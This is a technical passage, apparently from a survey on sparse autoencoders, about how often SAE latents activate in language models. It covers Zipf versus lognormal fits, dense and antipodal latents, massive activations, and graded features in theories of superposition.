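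The threshold for rarity depends on the dictionary, because the densities add up to an L0 that the researcher largely controls. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for finding text that activates chosen latents, uses SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, public collections for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models. It sets the low-density limit at 0.1% for the Gemma SAEs and 0.012% for the Llama SAEs to account for the difference in SAE size.

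The spread of the densities also depends on training. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a penalty that stops growing once a latent is strongly active produced many more high-density latents than the standard penalty did. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes an extreme case, a JumpReLU SAE in which about 10% of the latents were active more than 90% of the time.

### The ultra-low-density cluster

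Many of Bricken and colleagues' density histograms had two peaks. In one dictionary, the peaks were at densities of about one in 10 million and one in 100,000, and the second may have been two overlapping peaks. Almost all the latents in the denser group were interpretable. Almost none in the ultra-low-density group were, and Bricken and colleagues suspected that this group was an artefact of training.

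Neel Nanda repeated the experiment on another one-layer model and found that more than half the latents were active on fewer than one in 10,000 inputs. These rare latents had nearly identical encoder directions, so they responded to almost the same thing, and 95% of them activated on one input. But their decoder directions looked random. Training with a different random seed produced the same shared encoder direction, which suggested that it reflected something real about the language model.

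Anthropic later proposed an explanation for the shared direction. A latent without a useful direction adds error and incurs a penalty each time it activates, so training pushes it to activate less. Its weights shrink towards zero on most neurons, leaving weights on a few neurons that are weakly active across the whole dataset. Because the input from these neurons is nearly constant, the weights act as an extra negative bias that keeps the latent switched off. All such latents end up with similar weights. They can remain at very low densities because training adjusts them only when they activate.

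Gao and colleagues found no second peak in their own histograms, which fits this explanation. They used TopK instead of the penalty and added a training term that trains dead latents to help reconstruct the model's activations. The cluster is therefore poor evidence that language models have a separate population of extremely rare features.

Rare features may still exist even if an SAE doesn't find them. Bricken and colleagues expected them to be harder to find because the SAE sees few examples of them, and they continued to find rarer latents as they used larger dictionaries. The rare end of a histogram can therefore include latents that match no feature and omit features that do exist.

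### Zipf and lognormal fits

Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, analysed SAEs that Gao and colleagues had released, and fitted the densities with a modified form of Zipf's law:

pᵢ ∝ 1/(i + β)^α

For activations the size of GPT-2 small's, α was about 1.0 and β about 6.8. β flattens the top of the curve, so the most active latent is only about twice as active as the tenth, rather than ten times as active, as it would be under pure Zipf. The curve accounted for 98.2% of the variation overall (R² = 0.982) and 99.6% for ranks 100 to 20,000. Beyond rank 20,000, the latents were less active than the curve predicts. Ayonrinde attributes this to training, in which a rarely active latent receives few updates, becomes less useful and then activates even less.

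Ayonrinde also designed an SAE that sets each latent's quota of tokens according to the fitted curve. These quotas guarantee a Zipf distribution, so finding one in such an SAE would not be evidence about the language model.

Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs of three sizes on an early layer of Gemma 2 2B. Their rank plots had slopes between −1.00 and −1.20, with an R² of 0.868 to 0.887, and density again fell faster at the rare end. The rare end of their curve is unreliable because they counted activations on only 100,000 tokens. A latent with a density of one in 10,000 would activate about ten times in that sample, so its estimated density would have an error of roughly a third. But Ayonrinde saw a similar drop with a method meant for samples of around 100 million tokens, so small samples are unlikely to be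 the whole explanation.

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), Michaud, Gorton and McGrath measured shallower slopes of −0.74 and −0.57 between ranks 100 and 10,000 for two Gemma Scope SAEs. They warn that the network's features may not follow these slopes, because absorption can make a general concept's latent activate less often, a latent may respond to a combination of features, and several latents may split one multi-dimensional feature between them.

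Michaud and colleagues also describe a "highly speculative" estimate that does not use an SAE. If a language model learns features in order of frequency, how fast its loss falls with size should show how fast feature frequencies fall with rank. Published scaling results would then imply slopes between about −1.07 and −1.34. They treat the Gemma Scope slopes as comparable to the exponent α in pᵢ ∝ i^−(1+α), but by that formula those slopes would make α negative. The Gemma Scope slopes therefore imply that density falls more slowly than Zipf's law, while the scaling estimate implies that it falls more quickly.

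Gao and colleagues counted activations on 15 million tokens and found that feature densities were roughly lognormal. Ayonrinde describes the densities differently but used SAEs from the same project, so the difference may be due more to the choice of curve than to the data.

### Why the two curves are hard to tell apart

A lognormal distribution bends on a rank plot, but it can bend slowly enough to look straight over a limited range. Suppose that a dictionary of 32,768 latents has exactly lognormal densities, with one standard deviation equal to a factor of ten. Its rank plot then has these average slopes:

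| Ranks | Slope |
|---|---|
| 10 to 100 | −0.69 |
| 100 to 1,000 | −0.87 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | −1.36 |
| 10,000 to 30,000 | −3.95 |

Between ranks 100 and 10,000, the average slope is −1.12. The curve is flatter than this for the most frequent features and much steeper for the rarest. Ayonrinde found the same two departures from a power law, and Peter and Søgaard also found the steeper slope for rare features.

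A high R² doesn't show that feature densities follow a power law, because lognormal densities can produce one too. If the densities in a large dictionary are lognormal, a straight line fitted to the whole rank plot has an R² of about 0.82, however wide the distribution is. Fitting only ranks 100 to 20,000 of 32,768 latents raises R² to 0.96. Peter and Søgaard's values of 0.87 to 0.89 are therefore weak evidence for a power law. Ayonrinde's 0.996 is stronger evidence if the fit used log densities, although the modified curve has an extra constant to adjust.

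*Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) derives lognormal frequencies from a theoretical model of language built from random grammars. These frequencies look like a power law over a wide range because the apparent exponent changes slowly with frequency.

The two curves should differ most for rarely active latents. As activation frequency falls, the number of latents keeps rising under a power law but peaks and then declines under a lognormal. However, dead latents, small samples and failed training also distort the counts most in this range. The choice of curve affects estimates of how many features a network has, because many more would remain undiscovered if the power law continued.

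### Measurements from 2026

In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on models that convert text into vectors for retrieving documents. For one of these models, they plotted how often each latent occurred across a large collection of passages. The distribution was roughly Zipfian. A group of latents at the top occurred nearly everywhere, and below them frequency fell with rank less steeply than it does for words.

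*Visual Words Meet BM25* (2026) applied the same idea to image retrieval on seven image collections. Power laws fitted the latents' frequencies with R² values from 0.917 to 0.973 and exponents from 1.20 to 2.32. Only 0.25% to 1.83% of the active latents occurred in more than half the images.

Neither result is directly comparable with per-token densities. If a latent is active on 1% of tokens, independently from one token to the next, it appears in 63% of 100-token passages. Counting by passage therefore pushes many moderately dense latents towards 100% and flattens the top of the curve. The two studies do show that very unequal frequencies also occur in models other than GPT-2 and Gemma, including some that don't generate text.

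### A worked example

Suppose that a network has a million features and that the feature of rank i has density 0.5/i. The most active feature is then present on half of all tokens and the rarest on one token in 2 million. Adding up the densities gives

L0 = 0.5 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000) ≈ 7.2

so about 7.2 features are active on an average token. Five features have a density of 10% or more, and together they supply 1.14 of the 7.2, or about 16%. The 750 most active features supply half the total.

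The result depends heavily on the exponent. The table keeps the top density at 0.5 and changes only how fast density falls with rank.

| Exponent s | Features active per token | Features with density of at least 10% | Their share of activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 104 | 9 | 2% |
| 1.0 | 7.2 | 5 | 16% |
| 1.2 | 2.6 | 3 | 32% |

All three exponents are within or close to the range of published slopes, but they imply very different typical tokens, from one with about a hundred active features, nearly all fairly rare, to one with two or three, often including a very common one. Real SAEs also have very active latents, and Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that many of these represent something meaningful.

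### One sparsity level for every feature

Most of the experiments by Elhage and colleagues give every feature the same density. With a million features and an L0 of 7.2, that density would be about 7 in a million. In the Zipf example, the most active feature is about 70,000 times as dense as that, and the median feature, at one in a million, is about seven times rarer, so no single value of S describes both. A shared sparsity level would still fit badly if the densities were lognormal. In the lognormal dictionary above, the mean density is 14 times the median.

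Unequal densities do not necessarily make superposition harder. If the features are independent, about 26 pairs of features are active together on an average token, whether all the densities are equal or follow the Zipf example. The densities do affect which features make up those pairs. In the Zipf example, 29% of the pairs include at least one of the five densest features. A network could remove that share of the possible interference by giving those five features their own dimensions, which would use only five of the hundreds or thousands in a layer.

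The compressed-sensing estimate of the dimensions needed, n·p·log(1/p), supports the same conclusion. It extends naturally to unequal densities by summing pᵢ·log(1/pᵢ) over all the features. Without the unknown constant factor, the sum is about 53 for the Zipf example and 85 for a million equally dense features with the same L0. Features with skewed densities are therefore somewhat easier to store, because there is less uncertainty about which ones are active.

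Rare features are at a disadvantage. The toy network with five features dropped one that was only about two and a half times rarer than the rest, and in the Zipf example feature frequencies vary by a factor of a million. A network could still represent a rare feature if it mattered enough when active, so the outcome also depends on importance, which SAE histograms do not measure. Some newer artificial datasets use unequal densities, including one for testing SAEs in *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), where densities range from 40% down to 0.05%.

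### Word frequencies and hidden variables

Word frequencies give a reason to expect unequal feature densities, independently of any SAE. *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (2026) notes that Zipf's law, which was first established for words, holds approximately in almost all languages. A network that represents individual words will therefore have some features whose frequencies are as unequal as those of the words.

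Word frequencies also depart from a single power law. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* cites earlier measurements in which the distribution of word frequencies has an exponent of about 2 for common words and about 1.7 for rare ones, with the change at a frequency of around one in 10,000. An exponent of 1 + 1/s corresponds to a slope of −s on a rank plot (*Language-Statistical Analysis of Neural Audio Codec Tokens*, 2026), so the slopes are about −1 for common words and −1.4 for rare ones. Words therefore also become rare faster than Zipf's law predicts. Since counting words doesn't involve an SAE, some of the drop at the rare end of the SAE measurements may be real rather than produced by the SAE.

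But individual words can explain only part of the distribution. Clavié and colleagues had a language model sort their latents by type. About a third responded to particular words, and most of the others to broad topics such as archaeology or software development.

Aitchison, Corradi and Latham (2014) give a more general explanation in *Zipf's law arises naturally in structured, high-dimensional data*. They define the energy of an observation, such as a word, as the negative logarithm of its probability, so rare words have high energy. They show that Zipf's law holds exactly when energy has a flat distribution. A word picked at random from text that follows the law is as likely to be very rare as very common, because there are enough rare words to make up for how seldom each one occurs.

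Mixing different kinds of words can produce this flat distribution. There are few determiners, such as "the" and "this", and each is common, whereas there are many nouns and most are rare. Word energies within a single part of speech cover a fairly narrow range and do not follow Zipf's law, but the parts of speech together cover a wide range quite evenly. Aitchison and colleagues found that part of speech accounts for 58% of the variance in word energy. SAE latents could have unequal densities for a similar reason, since latents for punctuation, topics and personal names may each have their own typical range.

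Aitchison and colleagues also show that observations with many elements tend to follow Zipf's law if a hidden variable affects all the elements together. When the hidden variable changes, the energy contributions of all n elements shift together, so the range of energies grows in proportion to n. As the range grows, unevenness in the distribution matters less on the scale of the whole rank plot. In one of their examples, the elements are Gaussian with a shared variance, as in contrast models of images. The argument can fail if each element has its own independent hidden variable, if the first few elements determine the rest, or if some ranges of energy never occur.

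This second result concerns how often whole observations occur, such as the complete set of latents active on a token. It does not predict the densities of individual latents, so the simpler argument about mixing is more relevant to them. Both arguments imply that many kinds of structured data would produce a Zipf-like curve, so finding one is weak evidence for any particular account of how a network stores features.

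## Directions that are active on most tokens

Trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have a small group of latents that are active far more often than the rest, like the five densest features in the Zipf example. Sun and colleagues call a latent dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. Dense latents could be by-products of SAE training. They could also reflect something the network represents on most tokens, which would contradict the toy model's assumption that features are rarely active.

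The view that dense latents are by-products rests largely on how hard they are to interpret. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind scored latents by how well a language model could predict their activity from a written explanation. Denser latents scored lower at every sparsity level the team examined. Anthropic reported the same year that its researchers had often assumed dense activity was uninterpretable noise.

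### Removing the dense subspace

Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents are a by-product of SAE training. They trained TopK SAEs on activations from layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, its final layer, then removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. If training produced dense latents regardless of the data, the new SAE should have learned many of them too. It learned almost none, with a dictionary of either 16,384 or 32,768 latents. As a control, they removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, and the retrained SAE still had many dense ones.

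Longer training did not remove dense latents either. Their number settled within about 100,000 steps and then stayed stable.

The experiment shows that dense latents depend on particular directions in the activations, but it is weaker evidence that each of those directions holds a single dense feature. If 100 independent features, each active on 1% of tokens, all overlap with one direction, at least one of them is active on 63% of tokens. A latent along that direction could then be dense even though every feature is rare, and removing the direction would still remove the latent. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of this kind and leave open how to distinguish them from true dense features. Their control also matched the number of latents removed but not the variance removed, and the dense latents may well account for more variance.

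### Pairs of opposite latents

Many dense latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. To measure this, Sun and colleagues give each latent i an antipodality score:

sᵢ = max over j ≠ i of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) · cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

Here eᵢ is latent i's encoder direction, dᵢ is its decoder direction, and cos is the cosine between two directions. If both cosines are close to −1, their product is close to 1. Two nearly identical latents would also give a product close to 1, but Sun and colleagues checked for such duplicates and found none. For comparison, the cosine between two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 0.02.

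The score rises strongly with density, and most latents active on more than 30% of tokens score above 0.9. The pattern also appeared in GPT-2, at another layer of Gemma, and in both TopK and JumpReLU SAEs. An earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reports that the two latents in a pair are never active together.

A pair like this is what an SAE should produce if the network stores one signed quantity along a single direction. Let the quantity be v, which varies around zero, and let its direction be d. The SAE has to reconstruct v·d, but its latents cannot be negative. It can do this with two latents:

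v·d = max(v, 0)·d + max(−v, 0)·(−d)

An SAE can represent a quantity v that is present on every token with two latents, one for positive values and one for negative values. A single latent could also do this if the SAE's bias shifted the whole range above zero, but it would be active on almost every token. With two latents, the SAE can leave both off when v is small. For example, if v is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1 and both latents are off when |v| < 0.2, each latent is active on 40% of tokens and the SAE loses only 0.8% of the variance in v.

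Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, make the same argument about concepts with two poles, such as male and female. Their SAE keeps the k values with the largest magnitude, positive or negative, so one latent can represent both poles. It reconstructed activations better than TopK at most sparsity levels across four language models. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found a 30–40% improvement on artificial data but worse reconstruction than TopK on both real models it tested. The paper suggests that differences in training may explain the conflict.

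Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, trained another signed SAE on two language models. It explained nearly as much variance as a non-negative SAE with twice as many latents, or more. Between 4% and 77% of the latents, depending on the model and the location within it, were active often enough with each sign to calibrate both sides. But in a blinded check, the two sides of a latent rarely had meanings that anyone could name as opposites. Adjusting one signed latent pushed the model's output in two directions, while adjusting a pair of "opposite" non-negative latents did not. These results cover latents of all densities, so they are stronger evidence for signed directions in general than for an explanation of the dense pairs.

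Opposite latents could also come from two separate features that never occur together, since the toy model's networks placed such features in opposite directions. An SAE's activations alone are not enough to distinguish this case from a single signed quantity. Independent features would be easier to distinguish from a signed quantity, because two features that are each active on 40% of tokens would be active together on 16% of tokens and would partly cancel.

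In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues often found pairs of opposite latents among the ten densest, and the less dense latent in each pair always seemed uninterpretable. This fits a signed quantity with one recognisable end better than two separate concepts, although the researchers may have missed what the less dense latent means.

### What dense latents respond to

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B into classes, using public JumpReLU SAEs with about 16,000 latents per layer. Each class has its own automated test, with a cutoff they chose partly for illustration.

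Position latents track a token's distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. The test for them uses 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens. It computes the rank correlation between each activation vector's component along the latent's direction and the token's distance from the last full stop, the last newline or the beginning of the text. A latent counts as a position latent if the absolute value of this correlation exceeds 0.4. Sentence and paragraph latents are common before layer 10, while latents for position in the whole text appear throughout. Adding artificial line breaks did not disturb the paragraph latents, so they seem to track real paragraphs. Position is an obvious candidate for a truly dense feature because every token has one.

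The densest latents that Gao and colleagues examined by hand in GPT-2 small also depended on position. One was active on about 40% of tokens, more so later in the text, and another on about 35%, mostly earlier. Both would probably have been active more often if TopK had not set their weaker values to zero. A latent for repeated text was active on about 20% of tokens.

Context-binding latents appear in the middle layers and seem to change meaning from one text to another. In one text, a pair at layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for its buyer. In another, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. To test whether such pairs affect what the model writes, Sun and colleagues had Gemma continue a text with and without steering towards one latent. Another language model then judged whether the continuation was more like the earlier passages where one latent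 was active or those where the other was.

Sun and colleagues counted how often the judgement flipped and what share of the flips matched the direction of the push. If the push had no systematic effect, about half of the flips would match. For the pairs that passed the test, more than 75% matched, and one pair reached 81.5%. The judge labelled 53–80% of continuations unclear when given examples from other texts, compared with 2–5% when the examples came from the same text. This rise is weaker evidence than the flips, because any continuation will resemble its own text more than an unrelated one. Sun and colleagues also accept that these directions might represent a general property that is hard to describe.

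The unembedding matrix turns the final activation vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and some directions in that vector barely affect the scores. Nullspace latents involve these directions. Sun and colleagues took the ten directions with the least effect and measured what share of each latent's encoder direction lay in the space they span. In the layer 25 SAE, the share was below 0.2 for 99.6% of latents. Three quarters of the remaining latents were dense, and these dense latents made up 40% of all the dense latents in the SAE.

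A direction that has no direct effect on the output scores can still affect how confident a prediction is. Just before the unembedding, the network rescales the activation vector to a standard length (RMSNorm). If the part that affects the scores has length 3 and the part that doesn't, at right angles to it, has length 4, the whole vector has length 5. Removing the second part would make the first 5/3 times as long after rescaling, so the scores would spread further apart and the prediction would become more confident. Sun and colleagues found a pair of latents whose activity closely followed the entropy (the uncertainty) of the model's predictions. When they removed the pair's direction, the entropy fell, but the effect was much smaller when they held the rescaling fixed. Other nullspace latents had almost no effect on entropy, so knowing that a latent is in the nullspace does not explain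 what it does.

Alphabet latents raise or lower the scores of tokens that begin with a particular letter. A latent qualifies if at least 90 of the 100 tokens it raises most, or of the 100 it lowers most, start with the same character. At layer 25, 114 latents qualified. Of these, 21 were dense, making up 20% of the dense latents in that layer. The latents for R, M and U had densities of 16%, 15% and 11%, while a latent for tokens starting with "br" had a density of 0.6%. Alphabet latents are dense only in the final layer, just before the network outputs a token.

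Meaningful-word latents, most of them in the early layers, are active on nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Sun and colleagues used about 200,000 tokens with known parts of speech to test how well a token's part of speech predicts whether a latent is active. They averaged the share of active tokens and the share of inactive tokens that were classified correctly, so chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Many latents scored about 0.8. Such words make up a large part of ordinary text, so the property these latents track is itself dense.

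The last class consists of latents aligned with the first principal component, the direction in which activations vary most. One pair of opposite latents usually represents most of this component, with a cosine above 0.75. The other dense latents mostly lie outside the top five components, so high variance alone does not explain them. *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents* (Stolfo, Wu and Sachan, 2025) emphasizes alignment with the first component more and also reports the link to the unembedding matrix.

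Together, these classes account for fewer than half of the dense latents that Sun and colleagues studied. This is evidence that some dense latents carry real signals, but it doesn't establish that most do.

Anthropic researchers found similar results for a cross-layer transcoder, which is like an SAE but predicts what a network's layers compute instead of reconstructing one layer's activations. They found plausible interpretations for six of the ten densest latents in a dictionary of 30 million. Many of these were low-level, such as latents for commas, newlines and whether a sentence was likely to end. The researchers had expected such a large dictionary to split dense latents into rarer ones, so they took the remaining dense latents as a sign that such latents have some real role. They found no pairs of opposite latents, but a transcoder's latents describe computations, so one signed quantity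 need not produce two opposite latents.

### How the dense subspace changes across layers

In the early layers of Gemma 2 2B, the number of latents active on just over 10% of tokens jumps up and down from layer to layer. Sun and colleagues attribute the jumps mainly to part-of-speech latents and to variation between SAE training runs, because the jumps disappear at higher cutoffs. The share of dense latents is stable from layer 5 to layer 23 and rises in the last two layers.

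The directions of dense latents also change with depth. Sun and colleagues measured the angles between different layers' subspaces of dense latents, meaning those active on more than 20% of tokens. Layers 0 to 4 largely share one subspace and layers 10 to 22 share another, while the last few layers differ from both. Subspaces of randomly chosen non-dense latents were nearly perpendicular from one layer to the next, so the overlap is specific to dense latents. The classes of dense latents appear in an order that fits these changes, with position and parts of speech in the early layers, topics in the middle, and letters and prediction confidence at the end.

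### The same subspace from different latents

*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that SAEs trained from different random seeds find the same dense subspace but divide it into different latents. One would expect this if the quantities in the subspace are always present. For example, if two signed quantities vary on every token and lie along perpendicular directions, an SAE can represent them with two pairs of opposite latents, with about two latents active per token. Rotating both pairs by 45 degrees within the same plane leaves the reconstruction and the number of active latents about the same, so neither reconstruction error nor L0 favours the original directions.

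When features are rare, the original directions require fewer active latents. If only one of the two features is active, an SAE aligned with the original directions needs one latent, while the rotated SAE needs two. Sparsity therefore helps an SAE find the right directions. Dense features lack this sparsity, so the classes in the taxonomy may describe mixtures of the network's own features. Sentence and paragraph latents may be an example, since Sun and colleagues found them hard to separate.

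Sparse latents can also change between training runs while covering a similar subspace. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 with different seeds. The latents that almost never reappeared still covered a similar subspace each time. Their average density was 0.18%, compared with 0.44% for the latents that nearly always reappeared. Both averages are far below 10%, so the result provides little evidence about dense latents in particular, but it does show that agreement on a subspace cannot by itself identify a dense feature.

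### Penalising frequent latents

Smith and colleagues took the opposite approach and tried to train dense latents away. They first noted that an L0 penalty treats one latent with a density of 50% the same as fifty latents with a density of 1%, so dense latents can form whenever they help reconstruction. The new penalty adds a term that grows with the square of each latent's density pᵢ. Up to a constant factor, it is

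Σᵢ pᵢ + Σᵢ pᵢ²/p₀

where p₀ sets the density at which the squared term becomes as large as the ordinary one. With p₀ at 10%, a latent active on 1% of tokens costs 0.011, only a tenth more than before. One active on 50% of tokens costs 3.0, six times as much as before.

The penalty was tested on SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. It removed most latents that were active on more than 10% of tokens and barely changed the rest of the density histogram. Reconstruction at a given L0 was slightly worse than that of a standard JumpReLU SAE, but still compared well with that of a TopK SAE.

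Interpretability scores showed no clear pattern when averaged equally over latents. Smith and colleagues preferred to weight each latent by its density, because someone looking at the latents active on a token will see the frequent ones most often. With this weighting, the new SAEs tended to score higher than standard JumpReLU SAEs, although Gated SAEs scored best at low L0.

These gains do not show that the dense latents were artefacts. Smith and colleagues warn that their penalty may split a dense latent into several rarer ones that are just as hard to interpret. This is likely because, on the numbers above, fifty latents with a density of 1% incur a total penalty of 0.55, compared with 3.0 for one latent with a density of 50%. If each of the fifty is active in a different kind of text, L0 stays the same and reconstruction need not suffer much. One would therefore expect a small loss in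 reconstruction even if the original latent represented a real dense feature.

A reader raised a similar objection in the discussion of *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, which covers this penalty. The reader suggested that the dense latents might be axes of a dense subspace, in which case splitting them could move the SAE further from the network's features even as its interpretability scores improved. One of the researchers replied that this was "pretty plausible" and that they were offering the method as an idea for others to build on. Based on their own results, Sun and colleagues suggest reserving part of an SAE for dense directions instead of penalizing dense latents.

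### Outlier dimensions and massive activations

Activations also show non-sparse structure, most simply in their average. If activation vectors cluster around a point far from zero, every token shares a large component in the same direction. This component has a density of 100%, but an SAE can represent it with its bias alone, without any latents. It also causes little trouble for superposition, because a network can subtract a constant with a bias, and only variation around the average can cause unpredictable interference.

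*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* found that dense latents are unusually similar to the SAE's bias vector. The signed-quantity account is one possible explanation, because if a quantity varies around a nonzero value, the bias has to supply that value along the same direction as the pair of latents.

In 2021, Timkey and van Schijndel found that a few dimensions of GPT-2's activations take extremely large values, according to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026). These outlier dimensions caused problems when engineers tried to store activations in 8-bit numbers. Large OPT and BLOOM models lost accuracy unless engineers kept the outliers in higher precision, according to *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026). In 2024, researchers described massive activations, which are single values far larger than those around them.

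Outlier activations can account for most of a layer's variance. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with a maximum of 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B. In models with very large values in the middle layers, one or two principal components account for 50–90% of the variance there, whereas it takes hundreds of components in models without such values.

A direction with high variance need not be active on most tokens. Suppose one dimension equals 8,000 on one token in a thousand and zero otherwise, while 1,500 other dimensions each have a variance of 1. The first dimension is active on only 0.1% of tokens, but its variance is about 64,000, or 98% of the total.

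Massive activations resemble this example. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) found them on only a few tokens and in only a few dimensions. In Llama 2 7B, a block near the start of the network adds the extreme values, which remain in the residual stream until a block near the end cancels them. After normalisation, the affected tokens have nearly the same vector in every text, so they act like extra fixed parameters. Massive activations are sparse in the toy model's terms, but they violate its assumption that values are uniformly distributed.

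It is still unclear whether networks need massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues suppressed them by changing the normalisation, without making the models worse at predicting text. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes models of 160 and 290 million parameters that had a separate, protected channel for their output. The massive activations reappeared inside that channel, which the paper takes as evidence that they have a function. These results are compatible, since whether a network relies on massive activations may depend on its normalisation.

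An SAE latent can also be dense even though its largest values mark a rare event. Gao and colleagues always found a latent in GPT-2 small that took a value between about 14.6 and 14.8 on the first token of a text. It was also active at much lower values on later tokens, which brought its density to about 30%, a level that would suggest a common feature if considered alone.

### How much room dense features take up

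A network can give a few dense features their own dimensions and superpose the rest, as in the Zipf example. The toy networks kept dense features apart because overlap with a dense feature causes more error. Suppose a rare feature overlaps equally with two others, one active on 40% of tokens and one on 0.1%. Before any correction by the ReLU, the denser one causes 400 times as much squared error in the reading of the rare feature.

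However, the toy model does not dedicate a dimension to every feature active on more than 10% of inputs. In the two-feature calculation, even features active on half of all inputs gained slightly from sharing a dimension. A latent with a density of 40% is a strong candidate for a dedicated dimension only if it is the positive or negative half of a signed quantity that is nearly always present.

Sun and colleagues' figures for layer 25 allow a rough estimate of the dense subspace's size. The 21 dense alphabet latents are 20% of all dense latents, so there are about 105 in total. The nullspace figures imply about 120, but rounding in the percentages can explain the difference. With 105 latents, the subspace has at most 105 dimensions, or 4.6% of the 2,304 in the residual stream. If every dense latent belonged to an opposite pair, it would have only about 53 dimensions, or 2.3%. The subspace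 is probably smaller in middle layers, since the share of dense latents rises at the end of the network.

Setting aside 105 dimensions for the dense latents would leave more than 95% of the space for other features. By the compressed-sensing estimate, the number of rare features that fit is proportional to the number of dimensions, so the network would lose only about 5% of its capacity for them. The dense latents account for much more of the activity. The 105 latents make up only 0.6% of the dictionary, but each is active on at least 10% of tokens, so together they supply at least 10.5 of the active latents on an average token.

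This estimate comes from one layer of one model and counts only directions that an SAE found. It also assumes that rare features stay out of the dense subspace, which the removal experiment did not measure. A random direction would have 4.6% of its squared length inside a 105-dimensional subspace. If the network reserves that subspace, the directions of its rare features should have clearly less than 4.6% there.

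## Features with graded values and more than one dimension

Counting dense latents as directions, as in the estimate above, assumes that each feature is one-dimensional, meaning that its values fit on a line rather than needing a plane or more dimensions. The toy model assumes this too. It also makes separate assumptions about whether a feature has an exact off state or only becomes small, and whether its strength when on carries information or is always the same.

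Features in the toy model are exactly zero when off, have graded strengths between 0 and 1, and each need one dimension. Edge filter outputs are also graded and one-dimensional, but they have no clear off state. The hour on a clock face has no natural zero either, and it does not fit on a line without a break because it returns to its starting point.

### Theories that need features to be 0 or 1

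Much of the theory of computation in superposition leaves out graded feature strengths. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) assume that every feature is 0 or 1 and that only a few are active on any input. Their basic task is to compute the logical AND of every pair of features. One neuron can do this for one pair, because ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 when both features are 1 and 0 otherwise. To use fewer neurons, they connect each one to a random subset of the features, so that it responds when at least two of them are active. Averaging the outputs of the neurons connected to both features in a pair gives the AND of that pair, with a small error from other active features.

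Over many layers these errors could grow exponentially. Hänni and colleagues therefore insert error-correction layers, which reduce the interference between features. With these layers, a network d neurons wide can imitate a circuit with about d^1.5 features per layer, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Both steps rely on features being either 0 or 1. If a reading is 0.07 and interference is always below 0.1, the true value must be 0, so a layer can remove the error. If the feature can take any value between 0 and 1, then 0.07 may be correct, and rounding it down would destroy information. The AND neuron has a similar problem, because it outputs zero for strengths of 0.6 and 0.3 even though both features are present. Hänni and colleagues think it plausible that graded features are common in real networks, and acknowledge that their results do not cover them.

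Guarantees about storage survive better. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, considers m features with random directions in d dimensions, k of them active with strengths no larger than 1. Leaving noise aside, a simple linear readout recovers every strength to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

This holds for any distribution of strengths in that range. Identifying the active features also requires the weakest one to stand out from the interference. If the error can be as large for active features as for inactive ones, ε must be below half of the weakest active feature's strength. With a million features, ten of them active and δ at 1%, about 1,530 dimensions are enough if every active feature has a strength of 1. If some have a strength of 0.1, the bound rises a hundredfold, to about 153,000. Fewer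 dimensions may be enough in practice.

Features in the toy model have no minimum strength, so no fixed number of dimensions meets this condition for all of them. This failure has little effect on the toy network's loss because weak values contribute so little to it. A value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 is below 0.1 a tenth of the time, but those values supply only 0.1% of the feature's total squared size. A network can therefore store graded features with a small average error and still fail to distinguish a weak feature from an absent one.

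### What activation histograms look like

A histogram of a latent's nonzero activations gives some idea of whether the feature is graded. A zero-or-one feature should produce a narrow peak, and a graded one a broad spread. Several peaks could mean that the latent responds to different things at different strengths, or that it combines a real signal with interference.

The evidence is limited. Gao and colleagues report anecdotally that their histograms often have several peaks, especially in early layers, but they give no counts. One clear example is the first-token latent in GPT-2 small, which has a nearly constant value on the first token, as expected of a feature with a fixed strength. Its weaker activations on later tokens looked uninterpretable, and Gao and colleagues suspect they are interference.

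Weak activations are harder to interpret in other latents too. The strongest activations of the latent for repeated text mostly marked highly repetitive sequences, such as series of dates, but randomly sampled activations usually looked unrelated. Bricken and colleagues' Arabic latent was much less specific when weakly active. Gao and colleagues also compared TopK SAEs, which set weak activations to zero, with ReLU SAEs of the same size and similar L0. They described each latent with short token patterns. These patterns predicted a share of activations more than 1.5 times as large in the TopK SAEs as in the ReLU SAEs, with only slightly more false positives. This suggests that many weak activations in ReLU SAEs are spurious and occur when the underlying features are inactive.

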